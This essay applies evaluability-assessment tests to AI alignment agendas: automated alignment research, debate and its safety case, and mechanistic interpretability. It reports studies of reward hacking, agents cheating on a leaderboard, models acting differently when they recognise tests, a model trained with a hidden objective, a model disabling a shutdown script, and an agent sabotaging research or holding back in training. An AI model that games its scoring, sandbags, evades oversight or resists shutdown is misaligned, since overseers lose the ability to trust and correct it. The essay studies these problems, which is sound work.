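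In 2020 Boodhoo and Louw-Potgieter still found no empirically validated way to assess evaluability and only limited systematic evidence that assessments work. The Lisbon team's study of vaccine hesitancy plans has since added only weak evidence.

### When an assessment pays for itself

Davies concludes that the case for the method has to rest largely on its low cost. If an assessment costs 10 per cent as much as the evaluation, he argues, it pays for itself by making the evaluation 10 per cent more valuable. That is true if the evaluation is worth what it costs. If it is worth only half as much, the assessment has to make it 20 per cent more valuable.

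An assessment can also pay for itself by stopping a useless evaluation, but it may stop a good one by mistake. Suppose a funder pays £10,000 for an assessment before each evaluation costing £200,000. In 20 cases out of 100, the assessor stops an evaluation that would have been useless. In 5 cases she stops one that would have been worth £300,000 more than it cost. The other 75 go ahead as planned. The average gain from an assessment is then:

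0.20 × £200,000 − 0.05 × £300,000 − £10,000 = £15,000

The funder gains overall, but more than a third of the £40,000 saved is lost to mistakes. The gain would disappear if the assessor wrongly stopped 10 evaluations in every 100 instead of 5, or correctly stopped only 12 or 13 instead of 20. Her judgement matters more than the fee, since even a free assessment would lose money if it stopped 14 good evaluations for every 20 useless ones.

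The calculation leaves out improvements to the program and to the 75 evaluations that go ahead, which could easily be worth more than the fee. It also leaves out delays and the time staff spend answering the assessor's questions. Both increase if an agency assesses every evaluation it plans, including those that are obviously worthwhile.

An agency could use the same figures to justify a threshold. Stopping an evaluation saves £200,000 if it would have been useless and loses £300,000 if it would have been good. If p is the probability that it would be useless, the funder should stop it when p × £200,000 is greater than (1 − p) × £300,000, which is when p is above 60 per cent. In the example, 20 of the 25 evaluations the assessor stopped (80 per cent) would have been useless, so she was right to stop them as a group.

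To turn that 60 per cent into a minimum score, the agency would need to know how often evaluations of programs with a given score prove useless. It could find out by recording the scores and checking, a few years later, which evaluations had produced a credible answer that somebody used. It would also have to evaluate some low-scoring programs, because otherwise it would not learn how many of those evaluations were worth the money.

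## Alignment agendas tested on current models

Evaluators can apply the same four tests to an alignment research agenda as to a social program: agreed goals, a plausible theory, measurable outcomes and likely use. The tests are the same for experiments on today's models, research on what happens inside a network and purely theoretical work. The verdicts below are one reading of each agenda's public papers and research plans, and the researchers concerned have not reviewed or agreed to them.

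Documents leave out a lot that interviews would reveal. A paper mostly describes the experiments that worked well enough to publish. Two members of a group may disagree about what their agenda is for and still co-write a paper's introduction. A company may have decided how to train its next model before the results came in. So a desk assessment can find a gap in the written argument, but someone in the group may have an answer they never wrote down.

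### What a funder asks for

Grant applications should contain some of this information. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs a fund called the Alignment Project. According to the official grant page, *The Alignment Project*, the fund offers up to £1 million per project, and sometimes more. The first round opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September. According to the institute, applicants first submit an expression of interest. The institute checks their eligibility and reviews the quality of the proposal against preset criteria, then chooses who may submit a full application. Applicants must justify their costs by the project's scope and objectives, and the institute also considers how well the project fits its priority research areas.

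A project can be a good fit with a justified budget and still not be evaluable. A team that promises "progress on supervising advanced AI" could spend its grant as planned and publish three papers, and the institute would still not know what result would have counted as failure. If the criteria don't already require it, the institute could ask each applicant to name one result that would make them give up the approach, and a date by which they would expect to see it.

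The institute's own researchers have come close to publishing an evaluability assessment of one agenda. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) wrote out the argument that a training method called debate could make an AI system safe, and marked where they had no evidence. They concluded that the argument was not strong with current techniques. For most agendas, no one has written out the argument and its gaps this openly, so an assessor has to piece the theory together from introductions and lists of limitations.

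### Training against misbehaviour

The simplest agenda is to train a model out of a particular bad behaviour. Researchers choose a failure, such as lying under pressure, measure how often it occurs, train the model and measure again. Schoen and colleagues did this for covert rule-breaking, but evaluation awareness left the size of the improvement uncertain.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried the approach on ten failures. The results show how far such training can go, whoever designs it. They are also evidence about automated research, because AI agents devised the training methods. The ten failures were sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, power seeking, hiding uncertainty, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored), giving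 in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) and prompt injection (obeying an instruction hidden in the material the model is working on).

For each failure, the agents tried to improve a model's results on three to five tests. A method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. For example, a method that raised a model's honesty from 60 per cent of cases to 90 per cent would score 75 per cent. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also kept one test hidden from the agents.

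Anthropic, where much of the work took place, reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on the unseen test for all ten failures. The researchers then used Petri, which runs simulated conversations meant to provoke misbehaviour, and the trained models did better in almost every comparison. The models were small, with roughly two to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), but the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods that the agents developed against a single test did not carry over to others, so a project with only one indicator could have reported a success that meant very little.

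*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) had already reported that an automated agent could reduce sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak through further training. This makes the general result more believable, although both studies came from the same Anthropic fellowship program.

Judging by these documents, training against known misbehaviour is ready for a near-term evaluation. Its goal is a lower failure rate on named tests. The code and benchmarks are public, so other researchers can repeat the measurements, and any company deciding how to train its next model could use the findings.

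The theory is much weaker beyond that point, where it assumes that fewer lies in a test mean fewer lies in real use and that the improvement survives later training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are only proxies, and that they did not check whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, so a model that has learned to admit failure might unlearn it if claiming success earns more reward. Checking whether the gains last looks fairly easy. A research group could set a target in advance, for instance that a model keeps at least half its gain in honesty after a fixed amount of training on programming tasks, and everybody could see if the model missed it. Nobody can set a similar target for much more capable systems, because they may fail in ways for which no test exists.

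To address this last problem, Chen and colleagues propose training a forecaster on past generations of models to predict which failures will appear in the next one. They also propose developing better estimates of very rare failures and a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. The forecaster would be easy to evaluate, since its predictions would soon turn out right or wrong. But because it would learn from the failures of earlier models, it could easily miss a failure that appears only above some level of capability.

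### Automated alignment research

Because agents found the training methods, the same study also bears on the more ambitious idea that AI systems could do alignment research themselves. The usual reason for wanting this is a shortage of researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that there are far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them. The agenda could aim to fix known problems faster or to let each generation of models align the next. A funder has to know which goal it is funding, because the same experiment can be strong evidence for the first and weak evidence for the second.

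In the study by Chen and colleagues, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result. It then trained the target model for about half an hour, and the score appeared on a leaderboard that the other agents could read. A monitoring model checked the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

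For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety each spent up to eight hours on the problem and submitted 30 ideas in total, covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. At roughly $4 an hour per agent, a team of five would have cost about $130 for that time, excluding the computing time for training. Each researcher cost $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 in total.

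Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. This was a serious handicap because the researchers combined the tests for each failure with a geometric mean, which is zero if any result is zero. For example, a method that closes 60 per cent of the gap on three tests and makes no difference on a fourth has an ordinary average of 45 per cent but a geometric mean of zero. An agent could see the zero, find the test responsible and try again an hour later, while a human's idea was left with a score of zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero.

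The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck played some part in it. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about 3 points, the highest score would probably be about 8 points too high. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent tried to exploit this chance variation by resubmitting an unchanged method.

Anthropic's summary makes the difference between the agents and the human researchers look larger than it was. It compares the 85 per cent of the deception gap that the agents closed with 20 per cent for the humans, but the 20 per cent is an average across six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method on deception was 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, according to the same summary. The blog version of the study also has a stronger title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate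 Alignment Failures*, than the paper, whose title omits "reliably" and covers only "well-characterized" failures.

A fairer test would give the researchers the same leaderboard, the same computers and 48 hours of working time. Paying 28 people $150 an hour for that time would cost about $200,000, a small sum for a company that may hand over part of its research based on the result. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at the leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might do better than the people they recruited.

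The agents also relied on earlier human work. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods built on one published technique, and they closed 21 per cent of the gap without the survey of earlier research, compared with 29 per cent with it. That comparison rests on a single run in each condition. The reliance on earlier work may also explain why agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, since both groups had read the same literature.

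One experiment came closer to the second goal. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. The researchers rejected any method that made the model better at recognising tests, which rules out one obvious source of false improvement. But the agent was working directly to improve the Petri score that the researchers used to compare the models, while Anthropic's training had to address more than these ten failures. The two models also scored 156 and 158 on a general index of capability, so the experiment shows little about what would happen with a large difference in capability.

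Automated research passes the same evaluability tests as the training methods it produces when the goal is to reduce known failures, but it does not yet pass them when the goal is to align successor models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why, and its argument does not depend on agents deliberately sabotaging the work. Somebody eventually has to judge from all the research whether the next model is safe to use. There is no answer key for that judgement, and people are systematically bad at some parts of it. If agents learn from human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones that human reviewers miss.

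Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine evidence. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20 per cent chance of passing each of five safety tests. If the tests are independent, it passes all five about once in 3,000 times. But if half of that 20 per cent comes from a single cause, such as a shared assumption that makes all five tests useless at once, it passes all five about one time in ten. That is about 300 times as often as someone who assumed independence would expect, even though each test on its own is as good as before. Agents that share the same weights and training data are more likely than human researchers to share such assumptions.

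Chen and colleagues cite this argument and reply that their own task is comparatively safe to automate because tests fixed in advance decide whether a method works. This is a good defence of the experiment, but it limits what the experiment can show about research without such tests. *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives a broader reply, proposing to automate empirical work first and use it to improve how people check AI research. That order makes sense, and a funder could evaluate the plan by testing whether reviewers with the new tools catch more planted errors than reviewers without them. The planted errors would have to resemble the ones agents really make, and Bowkis and colleagues expect some of those to be unlike any human mistake.

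### Debate between AI systems

Debate is one proposal for checking work that is too difficult for the checker to evaluate alone. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested having two equally capable AI systems argue about a question before a judge, either a person or a weaker model, and rewarding the winner. A judge who could not find a flaw alone may still recognise it when an opponent points it out, so the hope is that honesty becomes the best strategy. Buhl and colleagues repeat an analogy from the original proposal that a single game of Go between strong players is evidence about which moves were best, even though nobody has played out all the alternatives.

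*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes mixed results from early debate experiments. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text the judge could not see. Another group found weak or no gains that year when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Some of the benefit Khan and colleagues found may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages, which would not help a judge who has all the information but can't follow it.

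Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps in the harder case. A stronger model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, the first model also argued for its answer without a critic. In three of five pairs of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

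In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the other two, the judge did its own checking in at least 67 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic but in at most 31 per cent with one, apparently because it had started to summarise the critic instead. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues call theirs a hypothesis. It is still useful, because a developer can measure both conditions before relying on debate. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so the benefit may have come more from a second opinion than from debate.

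In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind went further and used debate to train a model. The team had it solve mathematics problems, rewarded it only on the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, and used the correct answers to track its accuracy. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge remained about as good at spotting errors, and the model kept its accuracy for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6 per cent without a critic, 74.7 per cent with one, and 77.3 per cent when the model was trained on the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the first figure and the last.

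The gain of two percentage points is small. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, since a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training. But the result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In earlier trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer arguments and won almost every time, because the judge preferred them. The researchers think training by debate would probably lead to this kind of cheating by default.

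Human judges are a further difficulty. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, but did not improve when a single model argued for one answer. The judges were choosing between two statements, so even after a debate they scored only 7.6 points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Those who read a debate had also started lower than those who heard one side (41 against 51 per cent), which left them more room to improve. Among weaker AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, though the fall could be due to chance.

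Another study from the same month, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), found that when one debater used an argument aimed at a cognitive bias, the human judges sided with that debater in 121 of 196 cases (62 per cent). Judges tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical evidence.

Debate can therefore also be evaluated as a near-term program, at least where someone knows the right answers. An evaluator can measure whether a judge becomes more accurate, compare debate with a single advocate, and find that debate fails, as it did in two of the five pairs. There is much less support for extending the results to systems far more capable than their judges. Elasky and colleagues cite a study of four oversight games in which debate did best, but every method's success rate fell as the supervised system became stronger.

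### The safety case for debate

Buhl and colleagues set out what would have to be true for this last step to work. They use a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. They imagine an AI agent, slightly better than humans, that does AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for about 12 hours at a time and sends out something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The agent might sabotage the research, for example by inventing results. To prevent this, the developers train it by debate, before and during its use. The safety argument depends on four claims.

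| Claim | Support that the case needs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate well | Proof that good play is feasible, and signs that training has levelled off | No reliable way to show that the agent is not holding back |
| An agent that debates well gives mostly correct answers | Proof that a short debate matches an exhaustive one, and trials with human judges | Biased judges, and small errors that might change the outcome |
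| The error rate stays low during use | Continued training on the agent's work | Fails where a few errors could do great harm |
| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Subtle sabotage over a long period |

This is a better program theory than most social programs have. Each claim splits into smaller ones, and the diagrams include "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine a piece of evidence. Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence box blank in two places. One concerns whether small errors change the outcome of a debate. The other concerns their view that the main obstacle to good play is an agent that avoids trying certain strategies in training, so that training cannot reinforce them. They describe this view as mostly a hunch.

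The argument still lacks numbers, and the fourth claim shows why they matter. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and would need 30 bad ones to sabotage the research. If one action in 1,000 is bad, a typical run has about 10 bad actions, and the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million. If one in 300 is bad, a typical run has about 33, and about three runs in four reach 30. A roughly threefold difference in the error rate is therefore enough to turn a very safe arrangement into a hopeless one. The calculation assumes that errors occur at random, but an agent that wanted to do damage might save its bad actions for one run. Resetting the data centre should make this harder, though Buhl and colleagues concede that copies of the same model might coordinate anyway.

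Experiments published in 2026 provide some of the missing evidence. Kenton and colleagues show that a critic can keep a weak judge useful during training, at least in mathematics. The two studies of human judges are close to the trials needed for the second claim, and they suggest that human error is a serious problem, as Buhl and colleagues expected. Neither these studies nor the one by Elasky and colleagues tests whether a model is holding back.

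*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) compares alignment safety cases with those in established safety-critical industries and finds that the alignment cases rarely deal with hazards over the whole life of a system. This criticism is only partly fair to the debate sketch, which plans for continued training and checks during use. But the sketch gives much less detail about who would notice a problem and what they would do next, which an assessor would want to know.

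Buhl and colleagues accept that the third and fourth claims fail in high-stakes settings, which probably include the most dangerous systems. They reply that an early, carefully confined system could still do useful alignment research for later systems, and that some of the techniques might extend to harder cases. A year later, three of the four wrote with Bowkis and others that existing methods, including debate, may not work for automated alignment research, because they have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same errors. The use Buhl and colleagues had suggested for debate therefore also depends on solving this problem.

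The sketch has at least been used. Buhl and colleagues report that writing it gave them ideas for further research, which became the basis of the alignment section of the AI Security Institute's research agenda. An evaluator could now check whether funding went to the weakest parts of the argument, and whether anyone has found a way to tell when a model is holding back.

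## Mechanistic interpretability under the same tests

If a model's behaviour can't reveal whether it is holding back, researchers might find out by looking inside it. Anyone with a copy of a neural network can record every number it computes while producing an answer, but those numbers are unlabelled. Mechanistic interpretability is the research agenda of explaining a network's behaviour through these internal computations. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the most ambitious aim as specifying the whole computation, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode.

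In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei gives a small example from Anthropic, the company he runs. When a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, its internal representation of Dallas activates one for Texas, and the representations of Texas and "capital" together activate one for Austin. Researchers have proposed many ways that explanations like this one could make AI safer.

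### Nineteen reasons for the same work

In 2022 Neel Nanda, then a researcher at Anthropic, collected 19 of these arguments in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. Developers could check a finished model before release, or notice problems during training. Regulators could require such checks. Examples of models that only seem aligned could persuade sceptics that the danger is real. Nanda also included the hope that people could learn from a model's internals how it does a complex task, then do the task themselves and never deploy the model.

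Nanda wrote the list in one to three hours and did not present it as a plan, so it would be unfair to assess it as one. But he recorded a disagreement that shows why the choice of aim matters. Among the arguments that a small discussion group rated highly, the most controversial was auditing a finished model. Nanda liked auditing because a model gets no feedback in training on how its thoughts look from inside, so it has no chance to learn to disguise them. He doubted that a tool would keep working if it were used in training. Others in the group thought a skilled deceiver might learn to avoid incriminating thoughts, so they wanted to use the tools in training to keep any model from becoming that skilled.

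Suppose a lie detector catches 95 per cent of lies in a finished model, but only 10 per cent after a developer has used it in training. Nanda would have the tool he wanted, while the others would have almost nothing. Like the council and the head teachers, they would judge the same result differently, even though they could happily have worked on the detector together.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, went through Nanda's list and rejected most of it. He objected that researchers were pursuing too many objectives at once, and that nearly all of them could be pursued more directly, for example through governance work to get AI companies to cooperate, or behavioural tests to find out whether a model misbehaves. He also feared that the research could do harm by helping companies build more capable systems or giving them a false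 sense of control. He said he would appreciate a written plan from DeepMind and OpenAI setting out what they expected to achieve, which is close to asking for an evaluability assessment.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied in a comment on Segerie's post that he doesn't usually try to reason backwards from such aims to today's projects. He saw the work mainly as a bet that it would create abilities other safety methods could use. In a debate, for example, each model might criticise the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments. That may be a good way to do research, but a funder cannot tell from this reasoning what result would count as failure.

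Having many possible uses is not a fault in itself. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a later reply to Segerie, fairly argues that a blanket critique has to show that the research makes no noticeable difference to safety in the vast majority of plausible futures. Finding most of the 19 arguments for interpretability weak does not show this, since one good argument would be enough. But the funder still has to know which use of the research she is paying for.

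### What the researchers aim for now

Amodei's April 2025 essay concentrates on one aim, a "brain scan" for models that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei himself bet on having a reliable scan for even very advanced AI in 5 to 10 years, or 2030 to 2035. The company's target is more ambitious than his bet, perhaps because he also thought that extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

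A goal with a date is easier to check than the goal of "understanding", but "reliably", "most" and even "problems" are still too vague to check. Anthropic could fix this by promising, for instance, that the scan will find at least 80 of 100 planted faults chosen by outsiders and raise no more than five false alarms on 100 sound models.

Nanda's goals have changed more. He now leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In an earlier progress update, the team said its two main goals were to scale up one technique, the sparse autoencoder, and to do basic science on it. By late 2025 the team had given up on complete reverse-engineering. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attributes the change to disappointing progress, both in the team's own work and elsewhere. The interviewer Robert Wiblin summarised Nanda's view more bluntly: the most ambitious version of the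 agenda is probably dead.

Under the new approach, each project needs a "North Star", an intermediate goal on the way to safe AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests. It also needs a proxy task that researchers can try on today's models. They should choose a different task if success on it wouldn't make them believe they had moved towards the North Star. Researchers may also explore out of curiosity, with a clearer stopping rule than most research agendas have. The team aims to start looking for a proxy task after about two weeks and recommends extending the exploration at most once without one.

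### What a brain scan would have to show

For Amodei's scan to make AI safer, each of these links has to hold.

| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A deceptive model has some internal sign of deception | Plausible while the model is lying, doubtful before it has had a reason to lie |
| Researchers' tools can find the sign | Over 30 million concepts found in one medium-sized model, out of perhaps a billion or more |
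| Researchers can tell what the sign means | Some good examples, but many ambiguous ones |
| A model with a clean scan is safe | Almost none |
| The developer acts on the result | Some use of internal methods before release |

Segerie takes his doubt about the first link from the researcher Evan Hubinger. A model might behave well only because it reasons that this is a good strategy while somebody is watching, without having planned any later betrayal, so a scan for hostile plans would find none. Segerie illustrates the trouble with the third link using the example of a part of a network that responds to guns. The network may be dangerous, or it may just be able to recognise a gun.

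The fourth link has the least evidence. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden tendency to deceive, and the scan wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest models. If it detects 80 per cent of the deceptive ones, the chance that a model with a clean scan is deceptive falls from 10 per cent to 2.3 per cent. If it detects only 20 per cent, the chance is still 8.6 per cent, so a clean scan gives the developer very little information. Nobody knows the detection rate for models that have learned to deceive on their own, because nobody has a collection of models confirmed to have done so.

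Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher who commented on Segerie's post, estimated how complete an explanation must be for this kind of detailed work to compete with simpler methods. He thought researchers should be able to explain 90 per cent of what training had put into almost any randomly chosen part of a model. For a model with a trillion parameters, he expected the explanations to run to at least 200,000 pages. He thought a well-known study of how a network detects curves probably explained well under 10 per cent by the same measure. His standard may be too strict for an audit, which might need only the parts of a model relevant to deception, but it is specific enough that researchers could tell if the field fell short of it.

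### Repairing a test that the model recognises

DeepMind's main example of its new approach is much less ambitious, and it comes from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0 per cent, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team compared the model's internal activity on a pair of contrasting prompts to get a "steering vector", a direction that seemed to represent recognising a test. When they subtracted this vector during the tests, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

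This route to safety assumes that models behave better when they recognise a test, and there is now fairly good evidence that they do. The vector also has to capture that recognition, and subtracting the vector must not itself cause misbehaviour. The model's behaviour after the subtraction has to resemble its behaviour in real use, and the method has to keep working on more capable models.

Of the links that researchers can check today, the one about side effects seems to need evidence most. If the vector also contains something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could make a well-behaved model act badly. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened with Sonnet 4.5 but calls it an important possibility to check. One check would be to subtract the same vector in ordinary conversations that the model does not take for tests. There is no test recognition to remove in those conversations,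 so if misbehaviour still rises, side effects probably account for some of the 8 per cent. Nobody can check the link to future models yet, but researchers can test whether the method still works on each new model.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

A vector from a single pair of prompts did at least as well here as sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent years. Sparse autoencoders address the problem that a network represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so that most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things. An autoencoder is a second, simpler network that takes the list of activations at one point in the model, x, and rebuilds it from a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

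x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed starting point, and each f, which is never negative, measures how strongly one "feature" is present. In a common version, training minimises |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …). The first term penalises copying errors, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises heavy use of features. The autoencoder therefore learns to describe each x with only a few features. A person or another AI system then labels each feature, usually from the texts that activate it. One of Anthropic's features stands for "genres of music that express discontent".

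Researchers at first measured progress by how small the copying error was for a given number of active features. Google DeepMind now regards this as a mistake. Its team found designs that did better on that measure, but could not say what a somewhat smaller error would make possible. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that this error may be a poor proxy for the tasks that matter. Plausible labels aren't strong evidence either, because the method can produce plausible-looking explanations even of networks with random weights.

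In 2025 several groups compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, covers steering, where a method must make a model follow an instruction while working in a given concept. Simple baselines, including asking for the concept in the prompt, did better than the autoencoders.

For its own test, DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The team trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tried them on new ones, expecting detectors built from the readable features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to handle unfamiliar attacks better. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* that these detectors did worse than a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations fitted to labelled examples, which was nearly perfect. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

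In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for harder conditions in which sparse autoencoders might outperform baseline methods. The autoencoders did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to the baselines did not consistently improve on a combination of baselines alone. The autoencoders also looked promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simpler methods achieved similar results.

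Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that autoencoders could come close to the benchmark's reference method, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, when a supervised procedure selected and labelled the features. Poor choice of features may therefore explain some of the earlier failure. But someone using a supervised procedure has to know which concept to look for, and autoencoders were attractive mainly because they might reveal concepts nobody had thought of.

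This also limits the negative results. In all these comparisons, the researchers knew what they wanted to find or produce, which is when probes and prompts work best. DeepMind still considers autoencoders a powerful tool for discovering unexpected things inside a model.

### The auditing game

A test of discovery requires one group to hide something and another to look for it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the kind of system developers use to score answers in training. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. Amodei reports that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively.

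The three successful teams had the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages. This does not establish that looking inside the model made the difference. Even if access made no difference and three of the four teams were certain to succeed, there would be a one in four chance that the team with the least access was the one to fail. The successful teams could also read the training documents, a few of which were obviously suspicious. Google DeepMind admires the study but notes that some solutions "amounted to a fancy semantic search" (searching the documents by meaning). Ordinary semantic search was a good baseline for the same task.

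The setting is somewhat realistic, because a real developer would also have its own training data. But if a model learned a bad objective by trial and error, that data might contain no documents that reveal it. A better game would use perhaps twenty models, some without hidden objectives, and give half the teams everything except interpretability tools. The organisers could then estimate how many hidden objectives the teams find, how often they wrongly flag a model that has none, and how much the tools contribute.

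### Research with no fixed application

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, rejects the demand for a theory of how the work will reduce risk. In reply to Segerie, he asked readers to imagine Galileo trying to justify the practical use of astronomy. When DeepMind changed course two years later, he made the same point about Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted where their theories would lead, especially before forming them. Ngo thinks that habitually asking for impact within ten years steers people away from the most important discoveries.

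This is a serious argument against applying Wholey's tests too early, but it relies on famous successes. For each Newton, many others may have followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing, and a funder cannot tell them apart in advance. DeepMind accepts that the most important insights may come from undirected work and that some of the field should do it, and argues only that such work already attracts too many people. Segerie's figures on newcomers support this, since 14 of the 16 final projects in one AI safety training program in June 2023 were on interpretability. Ngo agreed that junior researchers probably put too much weight on it.

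DeepMind's approach has its own bias. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post, objects that requiring every method to beat simple baselines on a practical task selects for methods that do so, whether or not they help anybody understand the model better. Such a test can reject early work that would later prove more useful, just as candles would have beaten electric lighting in the year after Faraday showed how to generate a current with a magnet.

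An evaluator can still test basic science by its predictions. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere claimed that a model's refusal of harmful requests depends on a single direction in its activations. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply, and it does. This is good evidence for a scientific claim, but it does not show that any system has become safer. Shah, who otherwise sympathised with open-ended research, similarly liked practical tasks because a researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail at them. An evaluator could also ignore the stated aims and look at what the research led to, as in goal-free evaluation, but she would have to wait for results.

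### A verdict for each goal

These verdicts, like those on the other agendas, are a reading of public documents.

| Goal | Ready for evaluation? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a whole network | No | Researchers have not agreed how much explanation is enough |
| Show that a model is not deceptive | Not yet | Nobody knows how many deceptive models a scan would miss |
| Find planted faults in current models | Yes | The organisers know the answers |
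| Repair tests that models recognise | Yes, on current models | Researchers can compare behaviour with and without steering |
| Detect known kinds of misuse | Yes | Labelled examples and strong baselines exist |
| Explain a particular piece of misbehaviour | Mostly | An explanation should predict what would change the behaviour |
| Understand networks for its own sake | As science | Its claims make predictions, but not about safety |

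The goal of explaining misbehaviour comes from Google DeepMind's companion piece on possible uses of interpretability. The team would rather gather evidence about why a model did one bad thing than try to prove that it will never do another. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving mathematics problems, even though the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. They read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it clearly that allowing the shutdown did, it always complied.

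The explanation passed its test, but the researchers never had to look at the model's internals, so a funder of mechanistic interpretability might reasonably ask what her money had added. Her money may have contributed more to detecting misuse, since linear probes read a model's internals and use so little compute that they can run on every conversation. But probes require very little understanding of how the model works, so their success does not support the more ambitious goals.

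Whether anyone will use the results is less of a concern here than in many social programs. Lindsey's team applied its steering vector in an audit before the release of Sonnet 4.5, so somebody wanted the results in time for a decision. A developer would clearly also want to run the brain scan on every new model before releasing it, but the brain scan fails the measurement test.

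## Theoretical and formal agendas

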